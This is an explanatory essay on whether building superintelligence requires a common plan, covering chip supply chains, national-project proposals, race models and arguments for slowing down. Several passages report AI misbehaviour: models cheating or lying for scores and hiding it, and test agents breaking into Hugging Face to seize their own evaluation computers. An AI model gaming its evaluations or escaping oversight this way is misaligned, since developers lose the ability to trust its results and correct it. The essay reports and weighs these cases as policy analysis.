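The chip industry already shows how much companies can coordinate without anyone in charge of the whole. Engineers, many of them in California, design Nvidia's AI processors with software from specialist firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia has no factory to make the processors, so it sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC buys silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals, many of them from Japan, and prints the finest circuits with machines from ASML. Those machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months.

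The processor also needs fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC or a contractor joins the processor and memory in one package. Firms such as Foxconn build the packages into servers, which go to a data centre whose owner may have applied for a grid connection years earlier.

Nobody in the AI chip supply chain needs to understand all of it. When demand for AI chips exceeded TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging in 2023, customers waited longer and TSMC invested in more capacity. A central planner might have spotted the shortage sooner, but would have had to know a great deal about every supplier.

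Governments helped build the chip supply chain. Taiwan's government put up much of the money for TSMC in 1987, and American national laboratories did early research on the light source that ASML now uses. Neither effort was part of a common plan for AI, but a market with no public support might have taken longer to build the chain.

The chain also depends on rules that no single firm can supply. TSMC spends tens of billions of dollars on factories before they earn anything, so it needs patient investors and customers whose orders a court would enforce. Nvidia hands its designs to a manufacturer that also works for its competitor AMD, which would be reckless without intellectual property protection. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, cannot sell them to chip makers in countries for which the Dutch government refuses export licences.

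Hanson would add peace to these conditions. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he warned that groups who see a technology as a total war stop trading, tolerate little dissent and put everything into winning. The belief can be self-fulfilling, since each side has to arm if it expects the other to. He suggested ordinary commercial remedies for dangerous AI. Developers could carry insurance against harm to others and exchange shares so that each gained something if a rival succeeded.

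### If one firm keeps its best models to itself

UberTool kept its improvements to itself, and a frontier laboratory might do the same by using its best model for its own research and selling only an older one, or nothing. This would prevent rivals from training their own models on the best model's answers, which they could do if it were on sale.

The firm would lose revenue through its secrecy and learn less from customers, whom Hanson considers an important source of innovation. Its rivals would also have cheap access to slightly older AI abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Buyers could also switch between suppliers. But Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, in which a competitor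 using last year's model may lose.

Whether the firm could pull away depends partly on r. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, follow the same growth equation and learn nothing from each other, but one starts a month ahead. The second will always be a month behind, but the ratio of the first's ability to the second's will grow if r is above 1 and shrink if r is below 1. When the ratio shrinks, the second laboratory is catching up in relative terms, even without copying the first.

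Copying normally helps rivals advance, but secrecy can slow them all down. If four of five equal firms publish everything and the fifth publishes nothing, the fifth can use the findings of all five while the others can use those of only four. This gives the fifth a quarter more to work with, so the others have a reason to stop publishing too. If they do, each firm has only its own findings and all of them slow down. This could happen without anyone breaking a contract, so the property rights that hold the chip supply chain together do not guarantee the open exchange Hanson relies on.

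The secretive firm would still depend on its suppliers for the two chip loops, which would give them leverage over it. To get better chips, it would have to let Nvidia, TSMC and ASML use its model, or learn to do their work itself. The suppliers could ask for a high price or sell the resulting chips to its rivals as well. If better software alone were enough, the firm could avoid these negotiations for as long as its existing chips lasted.

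Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long that might be possible. Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

They also disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Hanson expected powerful AIs to respect people's property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a decisive lead and goals that conflict with ours. In his made-up numbers, sharing its technology and trading was worth 10 to the AI, and taking everything was worth 1,000. The laws Hanson relied on would protect people from such an AI only if somebody were still strong enough to enforce them.

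## The view that a state-led or joint project is needed

Some writers think that a state, or several acting together, would have to do much more than enforce laws before anyone could build superintelligence. They expect the final stage of development to cost more than investors will pay and to attract spies whom no company can keep out. They also doubt that governments would leave something of such military importance to competing firms.

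Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of advanced AI development within a few years. He presents this mainly as a forecast, which readers can now check against events.

### A forecast with dates

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. He thought the project would more likely be a joint venture, in which laboratories and cloud companies would work for the government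 much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and the researchers would not have to become civil servants.

By early December 2026 the laboratories had not merged and Congress had appropriated nothing on that scale. That doesn't refute his prediction, because two years of his window remain and he expected the government to be late. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

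His security forecast had a shorter deadline. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can hardly tell whether he was right, because successful spies keep their thefts secret. In one known case, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024 with copying confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. But those files concerned AI chips and data centres, not the research secrets Aschenbrenner had in mind.

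### Scale, security and military competition

Aschenbrenner makes separate arguments about scale, security and military competition. Only the argument about scale suggests that competing firms might never reach superintelligence.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the largest training runs to need a trillion-dollar data centre and thinks electricity will be harder to find than chips. He writes that American power projects can spend a decade in environmental review and permitting, while China has added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

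A merger would give researchers more chips. Suppose five laboratories have equal stocks, and each stock triples every year. Merging would give them five times as many chips as any one of them has, which each would otherwise take about a year and a half to reach alone. Research would speed up by less than five times. With Davidson and Houlden's guess of 0.6 for λ, five times as many researchers and chips would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, and the gain would be smaller if the laboratories were already copying one another.

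As long as investors keep funding AI companies, a merger only makes superintelligence arrive sooner. If they stopped, a merger could become necessary, because the next big step might require public money or every company's chips. Investors might well stop if a company lost the revenue for its next model because it judged its best one too dangerous to sell or had to keep it secret. A government can use taxes to fund something it never sells, as the US did with the atomic bomb. This is the best reason to think the last stage differs from the earlier ones, but it holds only if superintelligence is too expensive to build with one firm's existing chips.

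The security argument is that others could steal the technology. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that this alone justifies a government project. But he also writes that superintelligence in private hands would spread to dozens of rogue states, which assumes that private firms could build it.

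Aschenbrenner's military argument starts with the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors and swarms of drones might find and disable those weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence that a technological lead can overcome them.

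He also thinks a lead would improve safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. He therefore wants to move fast partly so that it is possible to slow down later. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that believing the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race. They propose making the AI industry more resilient instead, so that a country could survive a rival's lead and would have less reason to race.

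### What only states can supply

Even a rich laboratory needs the state's permission to build a power station or transmission line. The state can speed up that decision or offer land of its own. It can also investigate foreign agents, share secret intelligence about them and vet employees more thoroughly than an employer can. Aschenbrenner wants core researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with limits on their freedom to leave.

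Competition law is an obstacle to a merger and to some kinds of cooperation on safety. American law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so laboratories that jointly delayed their next models could face lawsuits. Joint research is easier to defend. In 1987, fourteen American chip companies set up Sematech to improve manufacturing methods together, and the government paid about half the cost. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give firms a legal defence against competition claims over agreements that serve national defence.

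A laboratory may also need armed protection. Large data centres have known locations and cannot be moved quickly, and companies are not allowed to run their own air defences. If foreign governments were ready to attack these sites, a laboratory would depend on its own government's willingness to defend them.

None of this requires a single project. The state can grant five permits, guard five companies and approve a limited agreement among them. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with defence contractors fits this arrangement quite well, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin protect military secrets under government rules while competing for contracts. Guarding five laboratories would cost more than guarding one, and a thief might get into the least secure. These are reasons to have fewer projects, but they don't show that separate firms could not reach superintelligence.

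### Four designs

Proposals for a joint effort differ in who would control it and in what they are meant to achieve.

| Design | Who would hold authority | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, through its own chain of command | Speed, secrecy and a military lead |
| "CERN for AI" | A council of member states | Public research capacity in some versions, safety in others |
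| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states, with votes in proportion to investment | Shared ownership and benefits, with one leading country |
| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders, under the law of the host country | Wide ownership without a new international body |

Aschenbrenner would widen the national project into an alliance. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would contribute to the chip supply. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

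CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, gives each member state one vote on its council and charges it according to national income. Some who want a CERN for AI mainly hope to give Europe the computing power and talent to compete. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, instead proposes a single secure institution for advanced AI and a worldwide ban on developing it anywhere else. An institution that had to guard dangerous models could copy CERN's council more easily than its openness, since CERN publishes its results and does no military work.

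In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial precedent, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. When it started in 1964, the United States held 61 per cent of the votes, and important decisions needed at least another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any proposal but needed partners to pass an important one. This gave allies some influence without requiring the United States to give up control. The Americans had a practical reason to share, though, because an international satellite call needs a ground station at each end. An AI company can sell its services abroad without foreign partners, although it relies on foreign chip makers.

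Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes the smallest change. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set safety rules and make expropriation less likely. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but quicker to set up than a new international organisation, which matters if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on profits but little say over how a government used the technology. If several companies developed AGI under this model, it would be decentralised coordination with better safeguards, so the proposal does not support the claim that superintelligence requires a unified project.

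### The case against a single Western project

Hadshar and Davidson examined the national design most closely, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively concluded that merging the Western efforts would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled a single project would have no rival of similar ability to check them. They could also keep the project's best systems to themselves, whereas competition between several projects gives outsiders access to strong models at reasonable prices.

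Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be more dangerous than government control. He does not want a company's chief executive to command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and he trusts courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain a government. He also suggests having the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. But he warns that a Chinese ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup. The same machines would weaken an American general's power to refuse illegal orders, so the existing checks would offer less protection once the project succeeded.

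A merger would end the race among Western laboratories, which might give them more time for safety work. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. The leaders of a single project with a large lead might feel able to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might see an openly national effort as a threat and speed up its own.

A single project might not be faster or more secure, either. It would have fewer sites and people to protect, but a thief who got in would find everything in one place, and a foreign state would have more reason to attempt a theft. Pooled chips would speed up research, while official procedures could slow it down. Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb includes physicist Leo Szilard's complaint that the authorities delayed the work by at least a year. A single project that chose the wrong technical approach would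 also have no competitor to show it the mistake.

### Keeping several routes open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026) declines to choose. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes its recommendation, called Freedom of Action, as spending money now so that the United States can still change course later. The strategy compares seven possible courses in three families:

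- Under coexistence, the United States could dominate AI and suppress other programmes, develop safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare society through voluntary commitments and independent testing.
- Under denial, it could seek a verified worldwide halt, stop its own frontier work and prevent foreign programmes by force if necessary, or build protected settlements in case everything else fails.
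- Under acceleration, it would rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe along the way.

The choice depends on five things nobody yet knows: how close the danger is, whether people can live alongside superintelligent systems, whether states can agree on restraint, whether one actor can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress others' programmes. A national project makes most sense if a decisive lead is possible and the United States could keep it. If methods and models spread quickly, the project's lead might soon disappear.

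*Freedom of Action* favours measures useful on several routes, such as tracking where large amounts of compute are, developing ways to verify agreements and preparing plans for a crisis. Mazarr and Agachi's earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), also ended with steps that they expected nobody to regret. But some options are available only for a limited time. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and merge them into one, so a state that waited for clearer evidence might be too late to start a project. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy is mostly acceleration for now, with too little spending on safety.

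### What Washington has set up

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national project in name. President Trump established it in November 2025 and officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it has a different purpose. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a platform for science. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, its director, Darío Gil, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity of the $1 trillion that Americans spend on research each year. National laboratories, universities and companies apply for funding as teams and usually keep ownership of what they invent.

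The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the mission had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, in fields from energy and health to national security. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry had promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The government is thus partly a customer of the laboratories it would have to direct in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

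Funding is short even for this more modest aim. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Even one trillion dollars, the low end of Aschenbrenner's "trillions", is more than 2,000 times the Senate figure. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has also had to deny that his office is taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

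Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the force coordinates federal policy and will not do AI research, so it is less close to the forecast than it sounds. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's role.

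Its main visible step since then has been a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The Justice Department has created its own task force, which acts as its contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says that one of the task force's aims is to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and that its impact remains to be seen.

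Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become more involved. So far they have supervised and encouraged the companies, but have not merged them, pooled their chips or taken control of their research. Having an intelligence chief lead the Force could make a later government takeover easier, but the office could just as well keep coordinating separate firms.

### Who has made the progress so far

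Competing firms built the leading models, partly with ideas and people from their rivals. OpenAI used Google's transformer, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Governments supported the chip industry and funded early university work on neural networks, but they did not direct the firms.

More unified projects have done less well. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry brought the country's main computer makers together in the Fifth Generation project, which spent ten years developing machines for logical reasoning. The engineers built working prototypes, but cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them, and today's language models came from a different approach. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, used a French public supercomputer to train the language model BLOOM. It released BLOOM in 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model of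 about the same size.

Neither project had nearly the resources that Aschenbrenner has in mind, so their results are weak evidence of what a government could do with trillions of dollars. They do count against the idea that a common plan is an advantage in itself. Companies have also had customers who pay for each intermediate version, which the builders of the atomic bomb did not. A state-led project would become necessary for reaching superintelligence only if that money ran out before the research succeeded, or if governments barred companies from selling what they had built.

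## The view that coordination is needed for safety and restraint

Many of the people who most fear superintelligence expect competing firms to reach it without a common plan. They think people need one in order to stop in time, or to go slowly enough to make superintelligence safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to stop or slow down "capability restraint". He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

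The case for coordination is that preventing superintelligence requires every laboratory capable of building it to hold back, because one success is enough. If five laboratories decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only about 33 per cent.

Each also has a reason not to slow down first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure on companies and countries in an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not ask for the slowdown itself.

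### Why a superintelligence might be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) takes the most extreme position. They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented calorie-free sweeteners to satisfy it. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep people alive and could defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

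The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best, since engineers can test a model and retrain it. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, doubts that testing and retraining will be enough. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better.

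His main example is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks these agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. The incident is good evidence that agents will break rules for a score, but much weaker evidence that they could overpower a government. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt such an incident could escalate that far.

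Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he admits that he has no quantitative model behind this figure. He also sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares affects how much slowing down would help. A slower pace would only postpone disaster if present methods lead to it almost regardless of how carefully people use them, but the extra time could save a great many lives if care makes a large difference.

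### A race between two teams

Competition can make developers less careful even when they all understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how this could happen. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

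A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.9, both know this, and e is 1. If both take every precaution, A wins by 0.2 to −0.1. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. That gives B an almost 70 per cent chance of success, whereas a win for A is worth nothing to it. A then cuts its safety to get back in front, B cuts again, and so on until B's safety reaches zero. B's score is now 0.9, which A can match with a safety level of 0.3. A still wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

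This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability. Halving e to 0.5 therefore raises A's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. B could still win by lowering its own safety to 0.3, but winning that way would be worth only 0.3 to B. Losing to A is worth the same, since it gives B a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. If e is 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution and still win.

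An enforceable promise by both teams to take every precaution would remove the risk. If e is 0.5, the promise would raise the expected value of the outcome from 0.6 to 1 for A and from 0.3 to 0.5 for B. If e is 1, B would get nothing either way and has no reason to agree, so A would have to offer it something, such as a share of the profits.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), again up to 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

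| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

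In this model, information about capability can make the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to give up a lot of safety to stay ahead. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it can be sure that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only their own if enmity is low and skill matters little.

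This does not make secrecy a good policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. Inspecting a laboratory's precautions also yields different information from ranking laboratories on a benchmark, and only the ranking intensifies the race in the model.

### When safety also helps a team win

The result depends on several assumptions that make the race harsher than a real one might be. The winner takes everything, so coming second is worth nothing beyond any goodwill between the teams. If several AI systems could share the market, as Robin Hanson expects, losing would matter less and e would be lower. The teams also choose their safety levels without first seeing any accidents that might frighten them into being more careful. But the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster understates the danger, because a reckless laboratory in third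 place might cause one too.

The most important assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. A reader commenting on *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objects that teams need some kinds of safety to build anything effective. For example, Christiano himself helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits the technique with making modern chatbots possible.

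If safety work were useful enough to make up half the speed lost to it, B would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake A. Even with e at 1, A could keep its safety at 0.6, so the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent instead of 70. If safety work made up 70 per cent or more of the lost speed, A could take every precaution.

Dario Amodei describes another benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once those recruits told them this was why. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for precautions that customers and recruits can see. A model that has learned to hide its cheating looks just as good to them as an honest one, so they would not reward the laboratory that paid to tell the two apart.

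### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. States would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a prohibition, but only until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. The statement is only a sentence or two long, which made it easy for people with very different politics to sign. It leaves open who would judge whether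 scientists agree and how anyone would enforce the ban.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when they need to. He expects a late stop to be much harder. If a laboratory builds a very powerful system and then holds it back, spies will have a strong incentive to steal it, and the laboratory could end up competing with a stolen copy of its own model. His approach is almost the reverse of Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead first and use it for safety later.

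Amodei wants a managed pace. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that two things changed his mind: the growing part AI plays in building its successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
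2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong by studying current models. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose.

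His second essay rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks. He calls both estimates very uncertain. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

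Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, and slowing down a little will not help. The comparison holds if nobody can tell how close the edge is. Amodei's position requires that evaluators can detect the danger in advance, or that researchers can make the system safe before developers reach that point.

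Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. If everyone paused together, only the first reason would go away. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not explain the third reason, and asks whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would help show how much of the dispute is about China and how much is about safety.

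### If only the careful slow down

Opponents of restraint argue that it would let someone less careful take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy in the White House, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by restricting chip sales and the copying of their models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

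The race model can support either side. If A keeps every precaution whatever B does, B can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 per cent, well below the 70 per cent of the race. But if there is also a team C with a capability of 0.85, B has to race against C, and the narrow gap between them pushes B's safety down to 0.05. A's restraint then raises the chance of disaster from 70 to 95 per cent. Holding back alone is most dangerous when the trailing teams are close in capability.

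Proponents of restraint reply that Chinese laboratories would also slow down, at least somewhat, if American ones did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about seven months behind on public releases. It cites an estimate that America's advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese firms make up half of that lead by training on the answers of American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese firms would have less to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American laboratories would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

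The evidence for the size of this effect is scarce, and it supports a slowdown of months better than one of years. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the delay he wants, so he puts great weight on an agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

### Who would control the pace

Restraint could also concentrate power. An agreement among today's leading companies might protect them from new competitors, and Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A worldwide ban would need an authority that could inspect data centres in every country. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers to reduce the number of teams, but mergers would leave fewer people to check one another.

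Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. They would be the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. The small number makes restraint look more feasible, but it also worries people like Karpf.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. Such an assembly might make a slowdown more legitimate, but governments would still need to enforce it. Defenders of restraint can add that a race concentrates power too, since the winner may have technology that nobody else can match.

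### The people who would die waiting

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, has since argued against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive now and assumes they have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, their life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so on this simple reckoning they would gain from superintelligence even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing them all.

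This compares building superintelligence with never building it. The same reckoning gives a different result when the choice is between building it now and building it later. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of the population. If launching today carried a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to about 19.4 per cent, and a ten-year delay if it cut the risk to about 14 per cent. Bostrom's argument therefore favours waiting while safety research is making good progress, and counts against waiting once that progress stalls. In many versions of his model, the best course is to move quickly to a system that is nearly ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Christiano would object that this is when spies would most want to steal it.

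The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, because the people who might never exist far outnumber those who would die during the delay.

A slowdown would not take away the AI that people already have. 80,000 Hours notes that scientists and businesses could keep finding uses for today's models even if nobody built anything more powerful. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years by making only chips that run existing ones. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's less strict plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But under either plan, a patient whose cure depends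 on a better model than today's could die before anyone was allowed to build it.

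## The view that institutions set the pace

Before a better model could cure that patient, people would have to build a product around it, test the treatment it suggested, license that treatment and teach doctors to use it. Some researchers think that steps like these, more than the speed of AI research, determine how fast AI changes a society. On this view, nobody would have to negotiate a slowdown, because firms, regulators and professions already adopt new technology at their own pace.

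Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, and they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that they expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly. So neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Evidence that most firms had quickly reorganised their work around AI would count against it.

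### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, uses language models as the example:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model itself.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn what to do with the products, for instance by making simple apps.
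4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt to the technology.

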